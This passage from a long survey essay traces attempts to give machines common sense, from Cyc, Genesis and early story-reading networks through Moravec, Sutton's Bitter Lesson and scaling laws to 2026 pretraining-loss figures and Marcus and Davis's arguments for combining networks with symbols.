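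Cyc found paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that searched for patients suited to clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was supposed to show the reasoning behind each match. Lenat claimed that 95% of the assertions Cyc used for the clinic's questions were already in the knowledge base. If so, Cyc's general knowledge was useful for a specialized task. But Liu notes that users had to build their queries by choosing among Cyc's suggested interpretations, so the system was not reading freely written English.

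American intelligence agencies were also customers. One product was a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks. When asked for a hypothetical attack on the Hoover Dam, Cyc once generated a scenario with a thousand dolphins carrying explosives, which suggests that it still lacked some common sense.

Cyc is hard to judge more precisely because its owners published little about how it worked and no scores on public tests. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests that this secrecy may be one reason. Liu considers the project a failure and finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence.

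In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), a group of more than thirty researchers, look back to Cyc and propose a new general-purpose store of knowledge, this time as a community effort.

Cyc is stronger evidence against hand-written common sense than the story programs were. SAM had three scripts and FRUMP covered about fifty subjects, so an optimist could blame their limits on too little effort. Lenat's team worked on Cyc for four decades and did not reach the point where the program could take over the work of adding knowledge.

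If Lenat was right that a machine cannot learn from text until people have given it a large base of knowledge, his failure would also count against every other approach. The limits of hand-coding would then mean that human-level AI is far off. Lenat and Feigenbaum held this assumption firmly, and their list of vain hopes included "If only our neural net were big enough." The assumption was wrong, because today's language models easily handle Mary's kettle and the box in a pen without a hand-built knowledge base.

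### Objections from inside the field

Drew McDermott of Yale had once favored writing common sense down in logic, but in 1987 he published "A Critique of Pure Reason" to explain why he had changed his mind. Supporters of the logical approach, McCarthy among them, hoped to write down what people know first and work out later how a program would use it. That makes sense if most thinking is deduction, because what follows from a set of axioms doesn't depend on the program that draws the conclusion. McDermott argued that most thinking isn't deduction. Someone who reads that Jane's piggy bank is silent and concludes that she can't buy the kite is making a good guess, but the facts of the story don't prove it.

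Nonmonotonic logic was supposed to cover such guesses, but McDermott and his student Steve Hanks had found a very short story it could not handle. Someone loads a gun, waits a while and then fires it at a man. Any reader expects the man to die. The logics of the time equally allowed the conclusion that the gun had somehow become unloaded during the wait and the man was still alive.

Several researchers published comments on McDermott's paper. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with him. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought he had not gone far enough, and compared him to a child who has realized there is no Santa Claus but does not want to believe it. McCarthy was less impressed, and in notes titled *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986) he called some of the difficulties real and others imaginary. He remained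 optimistic, though he thought the work might take a long time.

Lenat could accept much of this criticism. He and Feigenbaum had mocked researchers who hoped to "axiomatize the world, and deduce everything", and Cyc weighed arguments instead of looking for proofs. They also saw no need for the whole knowledge base to be consistent, since physicists had worked for decades with incompatible models of light. But McDermott's point about use was harder to answer. Besides entering facts, Cyc's builders ended up writing over a thousand specialized reasoners.

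The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith reviewed Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991). He complained that they had jumped from the broad conviction that intelligence needs knowledge to the details of a database, without a theory of what knowledge is or how symbols come to mean anything. In his view, a statement's meaning depends on the situation and on what someone is using it to do, and a system that takes no part in the world has no meanings of its own.

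Lenat and Feigenbaum's general answer to such worries was to build the system and see whether it worked. They thought premature theory had held back other young sciences, and they treated supposed limits in principle as engineering problems. Cyc would not need to see or move if it had descriptions of seeing and moving detailed enough for it to understand people who do. Lenat later dismissed the demand for a body as "mystical worship".

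He did make a concession on context. The first version of Cyc removed as much context as possible from its assertions and pooled them all together, and the team later had to add contexts back. Cyc's record cannot settle whether a program needs a body, because a program with no body and too few facts might fail for either reason.

### What language models might take from Cyc

By 2023, Lenat was looking for ways to combine his approach with the neural networks he had long dismissed. He and his co-author Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of relying on language models alone, complained that these models produce plausible text that may be false. They had received contradictory answers from ChatGPT, first that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. ChatGPT had also given a doctor a reference to a journal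 article that did not exist.

Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. It should be able to explain any answer, down to first principles and the source of each fact, and to revise old conclusions when it learns something new. It should also recognize that "Every Swede has a king" involves one king, while "Every Swede has a mother" involves many mothers. Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc's explicit reasoning could supply much of what large language models lacked, and that any trustworthy general AI would need to combine the two approaches.

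Today's language models easily answer the questions about Romeo and the Swedes, so those examples no longer show a need for Cyc. The demand for explanations is now a stronger argument for it, because Cyc can display the assertions from which it derived an answer, while a language model's account of its reasoning is more generated text and may not match what the network did.

Cyc needed help as well. Liu points out that the two authors considered ChatGPT often better than Cyc at understanding English, and hoped that such models could translate ordinary text into Cyc's logic. He finds this hard to reconcile with Lenat's decades-long argument that nobody can translate a sentence about a pen or a kettle without common sense, and that neural networks have none. If a network can reliably turn English into Cyc's logic, it must already have much of the knowledge that Cyc was meant to provide. Lenat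 could have replied that rough translations would be enough, since Cyc could reject the absurd ones, but that reply still concedes that the network would do much of the work.

### Genesis and the story of Macbeth

Patrick Winston of MIT also believed in explicit symbols, but he wanted to model how people understand stories rather than record everything they know. *The Genesis Enterprise* (Winston and Holmes, 2018) describes his program, Genesis, which handles stories of up to about 100 sentences in simple English.

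Winston and Holmes start from the linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky's idea that only humans can combine two mental expressions into a larger one while leaving both intact, and then combine the result again. This lets a person represent, for example, that John thinks the hawk will try to catch the squirrel. People can then link such descriptions by cause, purpose and time to form what Winston and Holmes call an inner story. Winston's "Strong Story Hypothesis" is that the ability to tell, understand and recombine stories separates human intelligence from that of other primates. He thought education consists largely of acquiring stories to reason from, in law and medicine as much as in literature.

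One of the first stories Genesis worked on was a short summary of *Macbeth*. Macbeth angers Macduff, and Macduff kills Macbeth. The summary doesn't connect the two events, but most readers do. A rule that people kill those who anger them would make the program predict a murder after every quarrel, so Genesis has a separate kind of rule, called an explanation rule. When a killing has no stated cause, the program searches earlier in the story for something that might account for it, finds the anger, and records it as the likely reason.

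In a creation myth of the Crow people, Old Man Coyote makes the world from a handful of mud, and the teller adds that you will never understand how. To represent this, Winston's group gave Genesis a way to record that one event led to another by unknowable means. They then noticed the same relation in many other kinds of stories. They also gave Genesis different cultural outlooks, because psychologists had found that Chinese readers tend to attribute violence to the situation and American readers to the killer's character.

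The explanation rule improves on SAM, which could fill only the gaps that its scripts covered. But Winston and Holmes added each mechanism because a particular story or human behavior seemed to require it, and they chose not to compare Genesis with other systems on public tests. They said such comparisons should wait until other systems showed a similar range of abilities. The results therefore don't show how well Genesis would handle an unfamiliar story, and its short, simple texts avoid most of the difficulty of ordinary prose.

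Winston and Holmes compared Genesis to the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft, so they were not pessimistic about machine intelligence. But they predicted that no neural network would have humanlike intelligence without "the equivalent of a symbolic abstraction layer". The word "equivalent" makes this hard to test. If a language model explains why Macduff killed Macbeth, a follower of Winston can say that it must have developed such a layer during training, but that would mean people didn't have to write the layer themselves.

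## The case for learning: from small networks to the scaling hypothesis

Schank, Lenat and Winston had people write down what their programs needed to know. Connectionists hoped that a network could learn the equivalent of a script from examples. Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and colleagues (1986) showed how this might work in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*. PDP, or parallel distributed processing, was their name for connectionism. "Schema" is psychologists' general term for an organized set of expectations, so frames and scripts are kinds of schema.

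### A bedroom with a sofa in it

Their network had 40 units, each standing for one feature of a room, such as being small or containing an oven. Two people imagined offices, kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms, and judged which of the 40 features each room had. The researchers used these 80 descriptions to calculate how strongly to connect each pair of units. The connection was positive between features that usually occurred together, like an oven and a refrigerator, and negative between features that rarely did, like an oven and a bed.

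To use the network, they switched on one or two features and held them on. Every other unit then added up the signals reaching it, and tended to switch on if the total was positive and off if it was negative. With "ceiling" and "oven" on, the network settled into a pattern that included "refrigerator", "sink" and "toaster". It had filled in the default contents of a kitchen, as one of Minsky's frames would, although it had no kitchen frame or even a unit for "kitchen".

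A room with both a bed and a sofa is awkward for a program that uses frames, because the program must choose between its bedroom and living-room frames or follow a special rule for combining them. The network settled on a large, fancy bedroom with extras such as a fireplace.

Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that schemas are patterns that emerge from many small connections when a situation calls for them, rather than things stored in memory. Schank had reached a similar view in 1980, when he denied that people have a ready-made dentist script. The idea also helps explain the confusions that Bower, Black and Turner found. If visits to a doctor and a dentist share most of their connections, people will easily mix up their memories of the two.

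The demonstration was very small, though, and people had chosen the 40 features. It also dealt only with rooms, whereas a network that replaced scripts would have to handle events that happen in order.

### Two networks that read stories

Mark St. John built such a network and described it in *The Story Gestalt* (1992). The network took in a story about a simple outing, such as a trip to a beach or a restaurant, one proposition at a time. After each proposition, it updated a single pattern of activity, the "gestalt", which represented the story so far.

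St. John trained the network by giving it many stories and questioning it about them. Each question gave a predicate from the story, such as paying, and the network had to produce the whole proposition, including who paid. After a wrong answer, a procedure called backpropagation changed each connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

St. John's network learned to remember what a story stated, work out whom a pronoun referred to, infer missing events and revise its interpretation as new information came in. It did all of this in the same way, by weighing everything it had read so far, whereas Charniak had needed separate demons for such tasks.

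DISCERN, which Risto Miikkulainen described in *Subsymbolic Natural Language Processing* (1993), was closer to Schank's SAM. DISCERN read sentences, paraphrased whole stories and answered questions about them.

Its stories came from three scripts: eating in a restaurant, shopping and traveling. Each script had three variants, so the restaurant could be a fancy one, a coffee shop or a fast-food place. Miikkulainen produced the stories by filling in fixed patterns with different people, places and things.

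DISCERN was a chain of networks. One turned each sentence into a description of who did what, another combined these descriptions into a representation of the story, and a third stored the result. Others generated the paraphrases and answers. Most of the networks learned by backpropagation from examples of their own task, and the same procedure adjusted the numbers that stood for each word. These numbers were random at first, but words used in similar ways ended up with similar numbers. The numbers for "lobster" therefore came to resemble those for other foods, although nobody had told the program that lobster was a food.

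In Miikkulainen's main example, John goes to a restaurant called MaMaison, asks the waiter for lobster and leaves a big tip. DISCERN's paraphrase added that the waiter seated John, that John ate the lobster and that he paid. When asked how John liked the lobster, the program answered that he thought it was good. His opinion was not in the story, but big tips went with good food in the training stories. DISCERN learned this link from examples, whereas SAM's programmers had to encode such links by hand.

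DISCERN also sometimes confused similar stories. Its memory had limited room, so a new story could overwrite part of a similar one, and the program might then give an answer that belonged to the wrong story. People make this sort of error too. More seriously, DISCERN represented every story as one of its known routines with a few slots filled in. It had no representation of goals or plans to use when something unusual happened, so it could not have followed the robbery that PAM understood.

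Both networks showed that a machine can extract a routine from examples and use it to fill gaps. But St. John and Miikkulainen had designed the routines that generated those examples, so people were still supplying the knowledge of restaurants by hand, though less directly than before. Nobody had shown that a network could find such routines in ordinary writing, and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that networks of this kind could not reliably recombine what they had learned. It was also unclear whether the networks were small because of a weakness in the method or a lack of computing power.

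### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed AI's slow progress on a lack of computing power. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated how much computing power a machine would need to do what the brain does. He started with the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job he thought engineers understood best.

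1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it works about as efficiently, matching the whole brain takes about 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) instructions a second.

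According to Moravec, the computers available to individual AI programs stayed at about a million instructions per second for most of the period from the 1960s to 1990, a hundred-millionth of his estimate for the brain. On this view, the failures of those decades show little about the methods, because no method could have produced human-level intelligence on such machines. He expected cheap computers to reach the necessary power in the 2020s.

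Moravec's hardware forecast was good. A high-end graphics card of the early 2020s performs nearly 10<sup>14</sup> arithmetic operations a second, although an arithmetic operation is not quite the same as one of his instructions. His third step is the shakiest, since the cortex may work quite differently from the retina. Even with enough computing power, researchers would still need to know what program to run. Cyc lacked knowledge more than computing power, and people would still have had to enter the missing assertions by hand on a computer a million times faster. Moravec's argument matters only if there is a method that turns extra computation into ability.

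### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that seventy years of AI research had repeated the same pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and satisfies them, but eventually progress stalls. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton thought there were two such general methods, search and learning.

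His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Schank had encountered an early form of this conflict at Yale, when he dismissed his colleague's program for recognizing spoken numbers because it had no theory of language.

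Sutton did not discuss Schank or Cyc, but his essay describes their difficulties well. He wrote that researchers should build in only the methods for finding complexity and let the machine discover what people have discovered. His evidence is selective, though. He chose his four successes after the results were in, and they do not show that the pattern holds everywhere. Two of them, chess and Go, have exact rules and a clear winner. The essay gives a good reason to favor methods that improve with computation, but no estimate of how much computation a given ability will need.

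Sutton doubted that the success of language models confirmed the bitter lesson, though many people thought it did. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that these models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen if one acts. A model that only predicts the next word has no goal in the world, so nothing counts as success or failure for it, and in ordinary use it does not learn from the results of its actions. He suggested that language models might turn out to be one more way of building in human knowledge, since they depend on a supply of human writing. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

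Schank had made a similar demand, but he concluded that thinking machines were far off, while Sutton thought researchers should work on another kind of learning. Today's models partly answer Sutton's objection. After learning to predict text, they go through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, giving them a goal and a measure of success. But their connections usually stop changing when training ends, so Sutton's complaint that they don't learn while in use still applies.

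### What a scaling law predicts

A year after Sutton's essay, researchers at OpenAI measured how language models' predictions improve with size. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

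Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss on text the models had not seen. When neither data nor computation was in short supply, the loss *L* followed a power law in *N*, the number of adjustable connection strengths (leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary):

`L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076`

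The formula gives a loss of 2.83 for a model with 100 million connection strengths and 2.38 for one with a billion. The second model's uncertainty is about equivalent to choosing at random among 11 tokens, compared with 17 for the first. Every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.84, a reduction of 16%. The next increase, to ten billion, would bring the loss down to 1.99. The absolute gain shrinks from 0.45 to 0.38, while the computation required keeps multiplying.

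Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of training data and computation. The exponent for computation was only 0.050, so ten times as much computation cut the loss by about 11%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022) revised these laws in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They added a constant for the part of text that no model can predict, and found that data should grow in proportion to model size, which meant that the largest models of the time had been trained on too little data.

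These laws gave the scaling hypothesis a firmer basis than Sutton's examples did, because a laboratory could use them to predict a large model's loss from those of smaller ones. But loss is an average over all text, so it leaves out most of what a reader would want to know about a model's abilities.

Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on an inference like the one about Jane's silent piggy bank. If a new model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 1% to 90%, it has gained much of the ability Charniak wanted. Yet its average loss falls by only 0.00045 (ln 90 divided by 10,000). A model could get the same reduction by predicting punctuation slightly better. Larger models often did stop making mistakes that smaller ones made, a pattern the blogger Scott Alexander cited in reply to Gary Marcus, but researchers could not use the law to predict which mistakes would disappear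 or when.

### The 2026 record

For several years outsiders could only guess at the losses of the leading models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. The figures measure how well each model predicted OpenAI's own code after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but before any reinforcement learning.

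GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, that model began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the newer model. Nobody could have predicted the mathematical ability from that difference, and OpenAI acknowledges that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. It expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

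The speed of the recent improvement attracted as much attention as its size. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the data, one before and one after a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

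Two years earlier, many observers had thought that progress from pretraining was slowing. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounted reports from late 2024 that large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's own figures partly support this view. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But the slowdown was temporary, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the new figures to confirm that pretraining still had room to improve.

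Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for a change, after GPT-4, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubted this. The token change came with GPT-4o, two years before the break in 2026, so it cannot easily explain that break. Microsoft has also tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code with the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819, well below GPT-4's figure. A single result from another company cannot confirm the change of pace, however.

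### How much of the progress is scale?

Loss barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in 2025, yet abilities grew faster than before. This does not fit the simplest version of the scaling story, in which laboratories pretrained bigger models on more data, loss fell, and abilities followed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracked the best score on an index that combines many tests. From April 2024 the score rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. The speedup began at about the time that companies turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

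Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, responded to OpenAI with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he stressed that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

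| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores were 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

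This refutes the idea that pretraining larger models explains all the progress. It is weaker evidence against the scaling hypothesis as its defenders usually mean it, because reinforcement learning is also a known kind of learning that improves with more computation. The table fits Sutton's view better than the view that prediction alone would be enough.

The sudden fall in loss in 2026 also needs an explanation, because a power law with a fixed exponent predicts that loss will fall more and more slowly if computation grows at a steady rate. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to automation, though AI had already made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models.

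gw (2026), an anonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation of the steep line in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use computing power it had been unable to exploit. The steep line would show a company catching up, and the rate should drop once the backlog is gone.

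A rough calculation supports part of this. Under the 2020 law for computation, lowering loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much computation. The true figure could be quite different, because the exponent comes from web text rather than OpenAI's code and the law ignores the unpredictable part of text. Still, GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and a 37-fold increase over three and a half years would be unremarkable. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year over that period, twice the earlier rate rather than seven times. But we would need the losses of later models to distinguish a backlog from the start of a faster trend.

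An increase of this kind does not require more hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months up to 2023. At that pace, better methods alone would supply a 38-fold gain in three and a half years. According to IT之家, Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations each. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so most of these Claude models used less than five times as much computation as GPT-4, though they are much stronger.

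The contributions of scale and ideas are hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help more as training runs grow. In his hypothetical example, a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times as large. A laboratory with small computers would have discarded that design. This fits Moravec's view that weak machines hide the value of good methods, but someone still had to find the methods.

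Gary Marcus gives scale even less credit. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he wrote that much of the recent advance probably came from symbolic tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. Those tools may explain much of the advance in finished products, but they cannot explain the fall in pretraining loss, which measures the network's own predictions before anyone connects it to a tool.

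If AI systems do a growing share of the research, past rates of progress may be a poor guide to future ones. Mowshowitz's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had recently been improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that research done by AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Lenat had reserved research for the last stage of his plan for Cyc, a stage that language models reached without a hand-built knowledge base.

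## The case for combining networks with symbols

Since the 1990s, Gary Marcus has argued that machines need both neural networks and symbols, because networks are good at recognizing patterns and symbolic programs can apply rules to new inputs. He does not want to replace neural networks with something like Cyc. His main co-author on the subject is Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who specializes in common-sense reasoning. They predict that a network without symbols will fail on cases that differ too much from its training examples, however many there are.

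### Systematicity

The argument began as a dispute about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "The girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know one sentence without the other, but no native speaker does. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others with related contents.

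They explained it by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. The thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John contain the same symbols for John and the girl, so a mind that can build one can build the other. In a simple connectionist network, by contrast, one unit might stand for the whole fact that John loves the girl. A designer could easily include that unit and leave out the one for the girl loving John.

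Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be wired to build and rearrange symbols. But they thought such a network would be a way of running a symbolic system on brain-like hardware, so connectionism would no longer be a rival theory of thought. Their argument therefore shows, at most, what a network must contain to think as people do, and sets no limit on what networks can do.

Paul Smolensky, one of the researchers behind the network that imagined a bedroom with a sofa, replied that a pattern spread over many units can have parts without being a string of symbols. He later worked out a method called the tensor product. Each person gets a list of numbers, and so does each role, such as the one who loves and the one who is loved. To put a person in a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a grid. It then adds the grids together:

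`John loves the girl = (John ⊗ lover) + (girl ⊗ loved)`

Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the lover role is (0.6, 0.8) and the loved role is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each number in a person's list by each number in their role's list gives one grid per person. Adding the two grids gives a grid with 3 and −1 in the top row and 2 and 1 in the bottom row. To find the lover, the network multiplies each row by the lover role and adds the products, which gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, the list for John. The same procedure with the loved role gives (3, 1), the list for the girl. A network that can represent "John loves the girl" this way can also represent "The girl loves John" by swapping the lists for John and the girl.

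Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that the symbol for John is not really present in the grid, so it cannot affect what the network does next. They also objected that people apparently cannot avoid being systematic, while Smolensky had shown only that a network *can* be. The second objection is reasonable against a theory of the mind, but it matters much less to an engineer, who needs only one network that works.

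### Copying even numbers

Marcus offers a simpler test for the dispute in his chapter *Relations between Variables* (2003), where he asks the reader to study four examples and guess the missing output.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

When people see examples of binary numbers being copied and are asked for the output for 1111, nearly everyone says 1111. But every number in the examples ends in 0, so 1110 fits them equally well, and some networks give that answer. Binary numbers that end in 0 are even, so these networks have learned to copy even numbers but get odd ones wrong.

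The cause lies in how such a network learns. Suppose it has one input unit and one output unit for each digit. After each example, backpropagation changes a connection to an output unit by this amount:

`change = learning rate × error at the output unit × activity of the input unit`

The last input unit is always 0 during training, so its connections keep their random starting values, and the last output unit learns to stay off. Learning to copy the first three digits doesn't help with the last one, because training adjusts each connection separately.

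People seem to make this kind of generalization very early. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of made-up syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", then played them entirely new syllables. The infants looked longer toward the speaker when the pattern changed, as in "wo fe fe", than when it stayed the same, as in "wo fe wo".

Marcus accepted that some networks can follow rules. A network with a single input unit that takes the whole number as its value, and a connection of strength 1, will copy any number, and he regarded this network as a way of implementing a rule. In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998), he had concluded that the networks then popular could not learn to extend a universal rule beyond their training examples, and that a design that implemented symbol manipulation might avoid the problem.

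Later experiments supported him at first. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice", and taught them the word "jump" by itself. The networks correctly carried out only about 1% of new commands containing "jump". But in 2023 Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary network on many small artificial languages, each of which required it to recombine words, and reported that it did about as well as people on similar problems. It still failed when it had to produce longer sequences than those it was trained on.

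Modern language models also avoid the cause of the even-number failure. They are transformers, which apply the same connections at every position in a text, so a model that learns to copy in one position can copy in the others. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described small circuits inside these models that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, even in random sequences. This copying is very close to what Marcus calls an operation on a variable, and the models learned it by predicting text.

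A trace of the old problem survived in OpenAI's models. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found in 2023 that the models could repeat almost any word, but not certain strings that were in their vocabulary and had apparently hardly ever occurred in their training text. When asked to repeat one of these, a Reddit user's name, ChatGPT answered "distribute". Like the last digit in Marcus's example, the string was represented by a part of the network that training had barely adjusted.

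Marcus was therefore right about the networks he analyzed and that a network's design matters, but transformers learn the copying rule without anyone adding it by hand.

### The lost wallet

In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis used a story from Laura Ingalls Wilder's children's novel *Farmer Boy* to show what reading programs lacked. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr. Thompson slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it. When Almanzo shows him the wallet, Mr. Thompson snatches it, counts the bills twice and is relieved that the boy has not stolen any.

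Marcus and Davis asked why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket, whether he had known before then that his wallet was missing, and whether all the money was still there. As with Jane's piggy bank, the answers depend on things the author leaves out, such as where people keep their wallets and what it feels like when one is gone. Many reading systems of the time answered questions by selecting a phrase from the passage, which did not work for these questions.

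They then turned to language models. Marcus tested GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the two of them tested GPT-3 the following year by giving it the start of a story to continue. The table paraphrases some of the worst results.

| Beginning of the story | Model | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Six frogs are on a log. Two leave and three join. How many are there now? | GPT-2 | Seventeen |
| Someone has left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not collected them. Where are they? | GPT-2 | At his mother's house |
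| A thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. | GPT-3 | The person drinks it and dies |
| A lawyer due in court finds a stain on his suit, but his bathing suit is clean. | GPT-3 | He wears the bathing suit |

Today's models no longer make these mistakes. They easily answer the questions about Mr. Thompson, and they correctly answer that there are seven frogs on the log and that grape juice is harmless. The stories and the right answers have been online for years, so they may have been in a model's training data. But current models also answer correctly when someone changes the names, numbers and drinks, which memorization alone would not explain.

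Even in 2020, the tests were better evidence about some abilities than others. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and a story in which someone sniffs a doubtful drink might well be about a poisoning, so its continuation may have been reasonable. Its answer about the frogs can't be explained this way.

Some defenders of language models complained that critics found a new test whenever a model passed the old one. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought Marcus and Davis were doing what scientists should, since it makes no sense to fix one benchmark for an empirical question forever. He was right that this was good science, because a researcher who wants to know how a model works should keep looking for its mistakes. But GPT-3's mistakes were poor evidence about what its successors could do.

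### What success reveals about competence

Csaba Veres, of the University of Bergen, argued that even a model's successes are poor evidence of general intelligence. He wrote in 2022 for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that wanted to know when AI would match people. His *My argument against AGI* runs roughly as follows:

1. Symbolic AI failed and neural networks succeeded, so many researchers concluded that human thought does not work by symbolic rules.
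2. Neural networks can also write correct programs in Python. By the same reasoning, Python does not work by symbolic rules.
3. But it does, because its designers defined it that way.
4. Success at a task therefore reveals nothing about the competence that underlies the task in people.
5. The success of neural networks is therefore no reason to expect them to reach general intelligence where symbolic AI did not.

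The first four steps make a good point, though "nothing" is too strong. A network that translates well does not prove that grammar is a myth. The fifth step needs the assumption that a machine must work as the mind does to match it. Veres denied making this assumption, but without it the argument is only about psychology. One of his readers pointed out that a machine might equal people in language, learning and planning while working differently. Another pointed out that smartphones already beat people at many tasks, but we learn nothing about the mind from them.

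Another reader asked why the argument would not also apply to brains, since a brain is a collection of neurons with no obvious symbols in it, yet people invented Python. Veres replied that brains must manipulate symbols somehow, and that they differ from artificial networks in many ways. When asked which difference prevents artificial networks from doing the same, he said too little was known about how neurons represent knowledge. He would support anyone who got a network to manipulate symbols, but thought researchers were nowhere near achieving this.

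This is a serious weakness. If nobody knows how brains manipulate symbols, nobody can say that artificial networks lack what it takes.
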